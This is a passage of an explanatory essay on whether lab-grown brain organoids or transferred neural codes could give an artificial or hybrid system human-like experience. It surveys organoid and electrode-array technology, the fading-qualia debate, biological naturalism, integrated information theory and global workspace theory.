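# Could Lab-Grown Tissue or Transplanted Neural Codes Give an Artificial System Human-Like Experience?

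## What is being proposed, and what would count as success

Researchers can grow small pieces of brain tissue from human stem cells, keep them alive for months and connect them to computers. Neuroscientists can also record patterns of activity in one nervous system and stimulate another with patterns they choose. Some people think this work could give an artificial system, or a hybrid of tissue and machine, experience like ours. A system has experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system, regardless of what it can do. There is something it is like to have a headache, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Sentience is narrower and means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A system that experienced only a faint, neutral flicker of light would have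 experience without sentience.

The proposals follow two routes. The tissue route is to grow living neural tissue and make it part of a machine. The transfer route is to take function encoded in one system (a brain or, in principle, an artificial neural network) and write it into a living nervous system. The two can be combined by growing the tissue and then writing a code into it.

### How neurons signal and how synapses store

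A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse in which the voltage jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. The spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so most of the information lies in which neurons fire, how often and when.

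A neural code is the pattern of activity that carries a given piece of information within a particular nervous system. Suppose a neuron responds to pressure on a fingertip. In a rate code, it might fire 10 times a second for a light touch and 40 times a second for a firm one. In a timing code, it might fire 20 milliseconds after a light touch and 5 milliseconds after a firm one. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machines that compute with living neurons, describes engineers using both kinds of code to feed information into neuron cultures. Rate codes are robust but carry little information, because the receiver has to average over time.

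The meaning of a neural code depends on the particular nervous system it occurs in. Forty spikes a second in a neuron signal "firm touch" only because of what that neuron connects to. The same firing rate in a neuron of someone else's brain, or in a culture that has never been connected to a finger, would have a different effect or almost none. The transfer route therefore requires translating the code as well as copying it.

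Learning changes synapses. Many synapses grow stronger if the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The lasting physical change that stores a memory is called an engram. In *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, Rao-Ruiz, Visser and colleagues (2021) attribute a memory to a sparse set of neurons that were highly active during learning. Animals still need those neurons to express the memory at least a month later, and stronger synapses between them probably help the whole set reactivate at recall.

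How far synapses explain memory remains open. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. That is well short of a consensus, and only 7% to 12% of those invited responded.

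Writing a code into tissue also changes the tissue, because stimulation drives spikes and spikes alter synapses. Schottlender and colleagues describe this in engineering terms as a channel that has memory and changes over time.

### Growing tissue and wiring it to a computer

A stem cell can develop into other types of cell, and laboratories can make one from an ordinary adult cell. A writer for Prospect followed the process with skin from their own arm. Researchers first turn the skin cells back into stem cells that can become any tissue, then guide these towards becoming neurons.

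Most machines that use living neurons still rely on neurons grown in a flat layer on a dish. Stem cells can also organise themselves into a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that resembles part of a developing brain. Despite the name, brain organoids lack a reproducible internal layout. *Recreating the human brain* gives this as one reason researchers have turned to assembloids, which are two or more organoids of different kinds joined so that their neurons connect.

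Researchers usually place such tissue on a microelectrode array, a chip with many small electrodes that can record from the tissue and stimulate it. When a neuron fires, the voltage in the fluid around it changes slightly, and a nearby electrode records the change. To stimulate the tissue, an electrode delivers a short pulse of current that makes the neurons around it likely to fire. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) specifies charge-balanced pulses, in which the current flows one way and then the other so that no net charge builds up.

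A computer can then close the loop. Encoder software turns information about a task into a pattern of stimulation. A decoder turns the tissue's response into an action, such as moving a robot's wheel, and the result of that action determines the next stimulation.

The computer and the tissue exchange signals through a small number of electrodes. In a comparison by Schottlender and colleagues, the CL1, a commercial device from the Australian company Cortical Labs, has 59 electrodes. The Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents out access to its organoids over the internet, uses eight per organoid. The computer receives only the signals that reach those electrodes and can stimulate the tissue only at those points. This would make it very hard to read or write a skill or memory stored across thousands of synapses.

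### What people have tried and what they have only imagined

Much of the tissue route already exists in the laboratory. According to Servais (2026), in *How scientists are growing computers from human brain cells*, researchers first cultured neurons on electrode arrays almost 50 years ago and first grew self-organised brain organoids in 2013. In 2022 Cortical Labs published an experiment in which cultured neurons controlled the paddle in the video game Pong. Nobody has grown anything close to a brain. Schottlender and colleagues put FinalSpark's cultures at between ten thousand and a million neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person, and the cultures last two to twelve weeks.

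Only modest versions of the transfer route have working examples. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and stimulated them to make the patient see simple visual forms. Experimenters have also reported moving memories from one animal to another. The ambitious version comes from public statements. At an August 2020 demonstration by his brain-implant company Neuralink, Elon Musk said that people would be able to store memories as a backup and that "You can potentially download them into a new body or a robot body" (Vanian, 2020). Five years later, he suggested that Tesla's humanoid robots might one day house a person's downloaded consciousness (Alleyne, 2025, *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years*). Researchers interviewed for *Neurologists aren't so sure about Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant startup* (Morris, 2020)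 were divided about the device itself, and some found no grounding in current science for its boldest speculative claims.

Strictly speaking, a download into a robot moves function from a living nervous system into a machine, which is the reverse of writing a code into living tissue. Both first require reading the code out of a brain in enough detail. NBC Miami quoted the neuroscientist Michael Graziano as saying that, for a whole human brain, this would take a scanner that captures about a hundred million times as many details as current scanners do, preferably without killing the subject. He would not be surprised if it took centuries.

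The combination of the two routes is mostly an idea. Its clearest statement comes from Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs the medical technology company Science Corporation. In an admiring interview, Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*, he talks of adding to a person's brain "patches of cortex… pre-trained to have some reasoning capability". The company has built part of what that would require. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* (2024) describes neurons grown from stem cells that sit inside an electronic device and extend their fibres into the host's brain, where they form new synapses. The company has tested this in mice, and the paper acknowledges that the technology is at an early stage. It does not describe training the neurons to reason before implanting them. The company's plan for people is more modest. The Next Web (2026) reported in April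 that it intended to place a small sensor on the brain's surface in patients who already need major skull surgery, and that the version containing living neurons was a long-term vision.

Barros and colleagues have published a framework in which tissue and an artificial intelligence (AI) program would adapt to each other. The AI would alter the tissue by stimulating it, and the tissue's activity would alter the AI. They leave open whether this coupling would achieve anything that neither part could do alone. An older proposal went further. According to Vice, a researcher named Aur suggested growing a brain from stem cells and integrating it with digital machinery, an idea the reporter thought "rather batty". Aur inferred that this was possible partly from work on growing liver tissue. That inference is weak, because a brain needs billions of specific connections to do useful work and a piece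 of liver does not.

### Three goals that people run together

Someone who says that grown tissue or a transferred code might "become conscious" could have any of three goals in mind.

The least demanding standard of success is *some experience of any kind*, however dim. Whether anyone has already met it depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a matter of degree and depends on how far a physical system forms a unified whole whose parts affect one another. According to *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), this is the only widely acknowledged theory under which present organoids would count as somewhat conscious. Servais reports that experts generally agree that organoids are neither conscious nor close to it. The two statements are compatible because many researchers do not accept the theory.

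*Experience like a human's* requires much more. A person's ordinary waking experience includes a scene with colours and sounds, a body, moods, and a sense of what happened a minute ago. Human cells do not supply these by themselves. A human neuron in a dish has a human genome but no eyes, gut, childhood or contact with other people, all of which shape what a person feels. If such tissue had experiences, they might be less like ours than a mouse's are.

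The third goal is *the experience or memories of a particular person*, which requires everything in human-like experience plus the right contents. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but few respondents seem to have held a view near it, since the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Even a successfully copied memory could give its recipient true information about someone's wedding without bringing that person back. If the original person were still alive, nobody would think they had moved into the recipient.

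The two routes mostly serve different goals. The tissue route is an attempt to create experience in something that probably has none. The transfer route usually starts with an animal or a person who already has experience, so a successful transfer changes what the recipient experiences or knows rather than creating a new subject. Transferring a code is an attempt to create experience only when the recipient is itself grown tissue, and nobody has tested that case.

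### Why behaviour and learning do not settle the matter

Instruments can directly record a system's behaviour, meaning what it does, but no instrument directly measures its experience. Learning is a lasting change in behaviour or response caused by past input. To show that a system has learned, an experimenter needs repeated trials and a comparison, for instance with cultures that received the same amount of stimulation without useful feedback.

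Many researchers carefully distinguish intelligence from consciousness. Barros and colleagues say they use "intelligence" to mean measurable, adaptive performance on a task, not consciousness or feeling. In the Arena Magazine interview, Hodak also treats intelligence and consciousness as two separate things that the brain does, and thinks engineers might build the first in silicon without the second. Others have been less careful. Servais writes that many neuroscientists complained that the Pong paper's phrase "embodied sentience" overstated what the cultures could do.

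Researchers study experience mostly by asking people about it. A researcher shows a person a faint image, the person says whether they saw it, and the researcher looks for what differed in the brain. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) argue in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that all empirical tests of consciousness ultimately depend on behavioural reports. Their example is the blind patient with electrodes in the visual cortex. Scientists know that stimulation produced a visual experience because the patient told them so.

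An organoid cannot report whether it experiences anything. If a computer printed "I see a light" when a culture fired in a certain pattern, the sentence would come from the decoder, which an engineer wrote. A lack of behaviour is also weak evidence that experience is absent, since a person who is awake but completely paralysed still has experiences. A complete map of every neuron and its interactions would not be enough on its own either. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's McGovern Institute, thinks it would still be hard to explain why we feel things as we do.

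### The kinds of evidence and their limits

Two assumptions dominate the debate. Functionalism holds that the right functional organisation is enough for experience, whatever it is made of. Biological naturalism holds that experience depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Philosophical argument can show what follows from each view and what problems it faces, but it has not shown which is true, and much else depends on the answer.

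Tissue-culture research shows which cells, structures and patterns of activity a laboratory can produce. It can help determine whether a proposed ingredient of experience is present, but only if a theory already specifies that ingredient. Well-controlled closed-loop experiments can also show learning.

Grafts put grown tissue into a host's body, where it may form connections and influence the host's behavior. But the host was already conscious before the graft, so any sign of experience may belong to the host alone. Memory transfer has a similar problem. If a recipient behaves as if it had been trained, something useful was transferred, but it could be a specific memory or merely a general change in how readily the recipient's neurons respond.

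Patients and volunteers in body-illusion experiments can say what they feel, so their reports are the best available evidence about human-like experience. But they all have human brains that developed inside human bodies, so what happens when they lose a sensation is weak evidence of what tissue that never had one would be like. Tests for consciousness have the same problem, because researchers calibrate them on people who can report their experience and then apply them to tissue that cannot.

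Surveys show what scientists, cell donors and the public believe, and rules set out what governments and funders will permit. Both can change what researchers are willing to grow, but neither measures the tissue itself.

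## Does the material matter? Arguments for and against living tissue

Growing neural tissue is a sensible way to give a machine experience only if the tissue contributes something that a chip cannot, or that nobody knows how to build into a chip. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam set out the view now called functionalism.

### What functionalists mean by organisation

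Functionalists define pain by its role, as the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to wincing, avoidance and the belief that something is wrong. Any system with such a state is in pain, whatever the system is made of. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject this view but trace how Putnam reached it. The same program can run on different hardware, and the same psychological state can occur in different species. Putnam thought the best explanation of both facts was that psychological states are computational states.

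That conclusion goes further than functionalism requires. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes functionalism, which ties experience to what a system does, from computational functionalism, which adds that the relevant activity is computation of the kind a digital computer performs. Some functions, such as digestion, are not computations of this kind. Someone could therefore be a functionalist and still doubt that a digital computer could have experience.

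The best-known argument that material is irrelevant comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. His paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) begins by defining functional organisation. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the current states and inputs determine the next states and outputs. The description doesn't mention material, so a bulb that lights only when two switches are on has the same organisation as a pipe that carries water only when two valves are open.

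The list has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough for a brain. His principle of organisational invariance is that two systems have exactly the same experiences if they have the same organisation at that level of detail and are in corresponding states.

Critics of functionalism had already described systems that seemed to refute any such principle. Ned Block imagined the population of China exchanging signals as a brain's neurons do, and John Searle imagined water pipes doing the same. Both found it incredible that such a system would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons has them, so our sense of what is bizarre is a poor guide to which systems have experiences.

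### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that the critics are right and a silicon duplicate of a person would have no experience. He then imagines a surgeon replacing that person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the electrical and chemical signals its neuron received and sends the signals the neuron would have sent, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. At every stage the patient talks and behaves just as they would have without the surgery.

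The patient starts with ordinary experience and, by assumption, ends with none. If the experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron could eliminate all of it, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law has a sudden break of that kind.

The alternative is that experience fades. Halfway through, the patient watches a basketball game, sees faint pink and sincerely insists that the players' uniforms are bright red. The patient is healthy, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything they are experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that a rational person in good working order can tell roughly what their own experience is like. If so, experience doesn't fade, and the silicon duplicate has it too. This is called the fading qualia argument, after the philosophers' word for the felt qualities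 of experience, such as how red looks.

The duplicate might still have different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers answers this with the dancing qualia argument. He imagines stopping the surgery at 10% replaced, then 20%, and so on. Red and blue look so different that the experience must differ noticeably between at least two neighbouring stages. The person at the earlier of those stages is then given the extra silicon circuit from the later one as a backup, next to the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that passes control between the two.

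Flipping the switch changes the person's experience of an apple on the desk from red to blue, and flipping it back makes it red again. But their functional organisation is the same either way, so they can't gasp, remark on the change or even think that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the faded basketball game.

He says that both arguments make the principle plausible, but that neither proves it. He also admits some small gaps: for example, the switch test doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, or unattended changes at the edge of vision.

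### Would the patient really notice?

Searle accepts that experience might shrink as silicon replaces more of the brain, but he thinks the patient would notice. In his version, the patient realises that they are going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could support this horrified realisation, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done in an intact brain, where they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball. That seems a good answer, unless thoughts can change while everything in the head that might produce them works normally.

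A more serious objection, which Seth attributes to Block, is that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on material, it would change as the material changed, but the patient's reports would stay the same because the chips reproduce whatever led to them. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Chalmers can reply that his patient misses the switch while staring straight at the apple, which is much stranger than overlooking something in the background.

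The dispute is mainly about how far to trust introspection. Chalmers relies on the fact that healthy people can generally judge their own experiences, but all of those people have brains made of neurons. The two sides disagree partly about whether the same reliability would survive in a half-silicon brain. His argument does show that denying experience to a silicon duplicate has an awkward consequence, but someone with independent reasons to think that life matters for experience could accept it.

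### Running the replacement backwards

A surgeon could also do the operation in reverse, replacing the silicon duplicate's chips with living neurons that have the same inputs and outputs, until the whole brain is biological. The stages are the same ones Chalmers described, so his reasoning applies just as well. If the living brain at the end has experience, and experience can't appear while all the patient's judgments stay the same, then the machine already had experience before the operation and the neurons did not add it.

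Someone who thinks experience requires living material would say instead that the machine began to have experiences during the surgery. On this view, it saw nothing when it first claimed to see bright red. The claim became true only later, and nobody could have told from the machine's reports when that happened. Whichever side is right, behaviour alone can't show whether the living parts of a hybrid matter to experience if they behave exactly like the parts they replaced.

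Actual hybrids don't meet the conditions of this thought experiment, which ends with a complete human brain attached to a body, where every neuron has a definite job. A culture on an electrode array is a separate piece of tissue with its own activity, which engineers write software to use. It hasn't taken over the job of any particular chip. The reversed argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a few thousand living neurons would bring a few thousand neurons' worth of experience.

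### Could anything else do everything a neuron does?

Chalmers's chips only have to match a neuron's inputs and outputs, but that may be very hard. Seth draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2016 that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how a brain works and the behavior it produces. A neuron responds to more than the spikes arriving at its synapses. Its energy supply limits its firing, surrounding electric fields influence it, and small differences in timing can matter.

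Those fields arise from the combined activity of many cells and are part of the brain's large-scale dynamics. Chips wired together like neurons could reproduce every synapse without reproducing the fields. This might matter for experience in particular, since some of the theories Seth lists link conscious perception to large-scale patterns such as synchronised rhythms.

Seth also reports the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes instead of staying at synapses. To respond as a neuron does, a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Seth also cites a 2023 proposal by Chintaluri and Vogels that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip replacing that neuron would have to reproduce these spikes even though it has no such compounds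 to clear.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. His principle concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation, so if silicon can't reproduce that organisation, silicon systems aren't counterexamples. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle would still hold if nothing but neurons, glia (the other main cells of the brain) and similar materials could have the necessary organisation, and so no other systems could be conscious. Someone could therefore accept all of Chalmers's conclusions and still think that living tissue is the only workable way to build a machine with experience.

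Some chemical details probably don't matter. Chalmers notes that molecules in the brain change constantly while their functional role stays the same, and we don't suspect that our experience of colour keeps shifting without our noticing. But nobody knows which details an engineer could safely omit, so Seth distrusts conclusions about the real world that start from an imagined perfect silicon neuron. His objection weakens the case for silicon, but it doesn't show that experience requires life.

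### Biological naturalism, from Searle to Seth

Searle's own argument against computational functionalism is the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. He thought putting the system inside a robot wouldn't help, because a camera would only supply more symbols.

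Searle also argued that simulating something doesn't bring it about, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. Bishop and Nasuto quote his condition that a thinking machine must have "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". Anyone trying to build such a machine would need to know which powers matter, and the condition doesn't specify them.

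In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong reader gives a functionalist answer to the rainstorm example by pointing out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Whether a simulated brain would have experience depends on whether experience is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and the two examples don't settle that. Seth accepts the underlying point. He says a simulation would be guaranteed to produce experience only if computation is enough for experience, which is the claim in dispute.

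Bishop and Nasuto add that a computation depends partly on how someone chooses to describe a physical system. For example, if cultured neurons are connected to a computer, one decoder could turn a burst of spikes into "move the paddle up", and another could turn the same burst into "down". If the culture has an experience during the burst, that experience presumably doesn't depend on which decoder is running. Functionalists can reply by limiting what counts as a genuine part of a system. Seth cites Derek Shiller's proposal that parts must perform their roles through their own causal powers, which would stop a bucket of water from briefly counting as a brain. Shiller doubts that present neural-network software meets this condition.

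Block has recently returned to the question of whether experience needs "meat". *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes the meat-based view as holding that consciousness may depend on the specific biological mechanisms that carry out a function, as well as on the function. An adding machine with gears and one with transistors do the same sums by different mechanisms. If experience depends on the mechanism, a silicon system could match a brain's computations perfectly and still lack the mechanism that experience requires. Neurons in a dish, by contrast, have the brain's electrical and chemical mechanisms but perform almost none of its functions.

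Searle's original biological naturalism treated conscious states as higher-level properties of what goes on in the nervous system. Seth uses the term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He reaches this claim through a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they don't match the signals. On this theory, what a person sees or hears is the brain's current best guess about those causes.

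The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, and Seth thinks these serve mainly to keep the body alive. On his view, emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well the brain is regulating the body. Individual cells also keep themselves alive, by constantly rebuilding their own material and maintaining their boundaries. Seth connects the brain's guesses to this self-maintenance through the free energy principle, a mathematical account on which both accurate prediction and staying alive involve minimising a quantity called free energy. He sees experience as part of the process by which an organism stays alive.

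This proposal is more specific than Searle's. It gives a reason to expect living things to regulate themselves, but it doesn't explain why only some of that regulation is felt. Bacteria regulate themselves too, and Seth deliberately leaves open what separates conscious life from other life, which is what a researcher growing neural tissue would most need to know. He also observes that every known conscious system is alive. But all of them also have nervous systems and long evolutionary histories, so the observation can't show that life is the crucial factor. Seth uses it only to argue that his view is no more speculative than computational functionalism, and he says he may be wrong.

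Published responses to Seth's article disagree about which parts of it to keep. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view but thinks Seth's wide-ranging use of prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that hybrids of living and engineered material, and the surprising abilities of very simple systems, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

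If Kleiner is right, "alive" may be a rough label for some other property that artificial systems could have. Seth allows for this, since he doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based.

### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between the two camps. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but think its computation can't be separated from its material. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes the resulting task as finding "the right kind of computing matter" instead of the right program. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, by Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, lists three features that Milinkovic and Aru consider central to such computing.

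The brain's processing is hybrid, combining separate events with continuous change. A spike either happens or doesn't, but voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly. These smooth changes affect when a neuron fires, and each spike alters them in turn. A digital computer can approximate smooth change as closely as its memory and speed allow, but only in discrete steps.

**Inseparable scales.** A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors because its designers ensure that the same program gives the same result on any working machine. In a brain, molecules, cells and populations of cells affect one another, so no level can be fully understood on its own. Metabolism gives the brain a limited supply of energy, and Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* presents this interaction between scales as a way of using that energy efficiently.

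A brain's activity changes its physical structure, which in turn changes its later activity. For example, synapses strengthen during learning. In a conventional computer, running a program leaves the circuits unchanged.

A silicon device can show something like the second feature. Seth describes experiments in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to configure reprogrammable chips. Some configurations worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The chips' behavior depended on their material, although they were not alive. Milinkovic and Aru object to present digital AI, but they also leave open whether an artificial system could have the features they describe.

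The main weakness, which Dror and colleagues identify, is that Milinkovic and Aru don't establish why these features should produce experience instead of merely accompanying it in animals. A beating heart has all three features. Its cells fire electrical pulses that interact with smoothly varying chemistry, all of this depends on metabolism, and exercise reshapes the muscle. If a heart has no experience, the three features can't be enough to produce it, though they could still be necessary.

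### Two theories that don't mention life

Integrated information theory, as Seth summarises it, holds that an experience is identical to the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system. The system's parts must form an irreducible whole that is more unified than any other grouping of those parts. The material does not matter as long as the parts affect each other in the right way.

Two simple units, A and B, show what "irreducible" means. Suppose each copies the other's previous state. Cutting either connection changes how the pair behaves, so treating A and B as separate units would miss something. Now suppose that A affects B but B has no effect on A. Blocking influence from B to A would change nothing, so according to the theory, the pair doesn't form a whole. For the same reason, the theory implies that a network in which signals travel only forwards has no experience, however clever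 its outputs.

A computer can simulate the two-way pair perfectly and still lack its structure. The computer stores the states of A and B as numbers in two memory cells. A processor reads the numbers, calculates the new states and writes them back, so the two cells don't act on each other as A and B do. The computer's physical connections also stay much the same whichever program is running. Under the theory, a network of real components could therefore have experience even if a simulated network with the same function had none.

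On this theory, the patient in Chalmers's surgery might keep their experience if every chip sits in its neuron's place and acts directly on the same neighbours. The experience might not survive if the surgeon moves all the chips' work into a program on one processor, even though the patient's behaviour stays the same. Defenders of the theory would therefore have to accept that a system could describe a rich experience while having none.

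According to global workspace theory, the mind runs many specialised processes side by side, such as those for recognising a face or planning a movement. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and becomes available to all of these processes at once. A sound that reaches the workspace, for example, can guide what a person says, remembers and does next. The theory requires only that the material can support specialised processes and a system that broadcasts information to them.

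Researchers developed global workspace theory to explain human brains, where the workspace consists of neurons. Broadcasting information doesn't obviously depend on living material, so Seth groups the theory with the computational ones. But even if the theory correctly explains how conscious brains work, it might not show that anything else with a workspace is conscious. Extending it to silicon requires computational functionalism as a separate assumption.

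### What each view implies for the two routes

| View | Growing tissue | Writing in a code |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Could be enough if the tissue has the right organisation, but other materials could be too | Enough only if it recreates the whole organisation |
| Biological naturalism | May be necessary, but need not be enough | Not enough by itself, because the recipient must be alive |
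| Biological computationalism | Supplies the right kind of computing, though other materials might as well | Loses part of the computation when separated from its original tissue |
| Integrated information theory | Helps if the cells form a unified causal whole | Matters only through its effects on physical causes |
| Global workspace theory | Helps if the tissue has specialised systems and a workspace | Becomes conscious only if it reaches a workspace |

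If functionalism is true, the case for using tissue is practical. Neurons come with signalling chemistry that engineers don't know how to copy, and they connect to each other without anyone designing the wiring. But those connections don't necessarily have the organisation that experience requires, and a carefully designed chip could come closer to that organisation than a disorganised lump of cortex.

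Functionalism also gives less support to the idea of transferring experience through neural codes than people tend to assume. A neural code is a pattern of activity, while functional organisation includes how the system would have responded to other inputs. A recording of a chess game contains every move played, but not how the players would have responded to different moves. Similarly, forcing neurons to repeat a recorded pattern wouldn't recreate the system that produced it. An engineer would also have to reproduce the connections that made one state lead to another.

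According to biological naturalism, experience depends on living processes, which would be missing if a person's neural codes were copied into an ordinary robot. This objection doesn't apply to writing a code into a living brain, which already has those processes. In grown tissue, a code could contribute to experience only if the tissue met whatever further conditions living systems need, and biological naturalists haven't agreed on what those are.

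Under integrated information theory, connecting tissue to a computer may also fail to make the whole machine conscious, because a conscious whole must be more unified than any system that overlaps with it. Neurons in a culture can have huge numbers of connections with one another, but a device such as the CL1 links them to a computer through only a few dozen electrodes. Any conscious whole would therefore probably lie within the tissue and exclude the computer. The combined machine would then contain something that has experience without having any experience itself.

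The choice between views can outweigh a lot of evidence about a particular system. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines a person's confidence in different kinds of theory with evidence about a system. When they applied it to current language models, the credence in consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn against reading this as a range for the true probability, because they chose the assumptions to show how sensitive the result is.

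### From neurons in us to neurons in a dish

People are conscious, and their neurons help to make them so, but it doesn't follow that a single neuron is even slightly conscious. Similarly, a choir can sing in harmony although no singer in it can do so alone. The argument that neurons in a dish must be a step towards consciousness, because neurons are conscious in us, therefore starts from a loose premise.

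Living neurons aren't enough for experience, even in a complete human brain. A patient under deep anaesthesia can lack experience while the same neurons remain alive and connected. Much of the brain's ordinary work also happens outside awareness. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that only some levels of the brain's processing give rise to experience, and that nobody knows why those levels differ from the others. If some working neural circuits in a conscious person contribute no experience, we shouldn't attribute experience to a loosely organised culture just because it contains neurons.

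"A step towards" could mean that the dish supplies something experience requires. If biological naturalism is true, the dish may do this, but only by providing living material, and every other requirement would still have to be met. The phrase could also mean that experience is more likely in the dish than in a chip that behaves similarly. Anyone who gives biological naturalism a reasonable chance of being true should accept that comparison, but both probabilities could still be tiny.

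The argument needs a stronger meaning, in which adding neurons brings the dish steadily closer to having experience. None of these views supports that. A culture could grow tenfold without acquiring a workspace, a more unified causal structure or any part in regulating a body. Progress would depend on how the tissue was organised, and a researcher would need to say in advance which form of organisation mattered and why.

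## Growing neural tissue: what exists and what stops it becoming a brain

Organisation may matter more than the number of neurons, and laboratories have limited control over it. To grow a brain organoid, researchers choose the starting cells, the nutrient fluid and the timing, then mostly rely on the cells to arrange themselves as they would in an embryo. The cells do this surprisingly well over short distances but much less well over the length of a brain.

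### From stem cells to an organoid

Growing neural tissue starts with skin or blood cells that researchers have turned back into stem cells. For *Analytic and Numerical Models of Oxygen and Nutrient Diffusion, Metabolism Dynamics*, McMurtrey (2015) grew organoids using Lancaster and Knoblich's published recipe. In this recipe, 9,000 stem cells stick together in a ball. After about six days the ball is roughly half a millimetre wide, and the researcher moves it to a fluid that steers the cells towards becoming nervous tissue. Five days later it goes into a droplet of Matrigel, a gel that supports it from all sides. After another four days the researcher puts the dish on a shaker to keep the fluid moving, and the organoid grows there for months.

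Inside the gel, the cells form rosettes, with the least mature cells at the centre and more mature ones further out. In a Live Science interview, *'We can't answer these questions'*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik compares this arrangement with the way the brain develops, but he stresses that the overall resemblance is loose and dislikes the nickname "minibrain".

The neurons also start firing without any input. Kosik checks whether they are communicating by looking for pairs in which one neuron fires within five milliseconds of the other, about the time a signal takes to cross a synapse. These pairs link into a network that forms without anyone designing it.

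### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

Neurons in a flat culture can become many different types, but Kosik says they don't form any interesting anatomy. Neurons grown in three dimensions do form some anatomy, but the researcher then has to choose between variety and control.

In an unguided organoid, the stem cells develop largely on their own. *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* describes unguided organoids with features of the retina, the hippocampus and several other regions. Kosik's laboratory often uses unguided organoids because they contain a broader mix of cells, but the regions end up in the wrong places. In a guided organoid, the researcher adds signalling molecules like those that direct an embryo's cells to form particular parts of the brain. The organoid then develops into mostly one region, such as cortex.

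Assembloids combine guided organoids. An early version joined tissue from the upper and lower parts of the forebrain, and certain neurons migrated from one into the other as they do in a fetus. According to *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication*, researchers have also joined cortical and spinal tissue to human muscle. Cortical neurons grew towards the spinal tissue, whose neurons connected to the muscle fibres.

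In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford built an assembloid of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the researchers lined up four organoids representing sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the cortex. Each was just under 2.5 millimetres wide and had nearly a million cells. After about 100 days they had fused into a chain about a centimetre long, and waves of activity were travelling from the sensory end to the cortical end.

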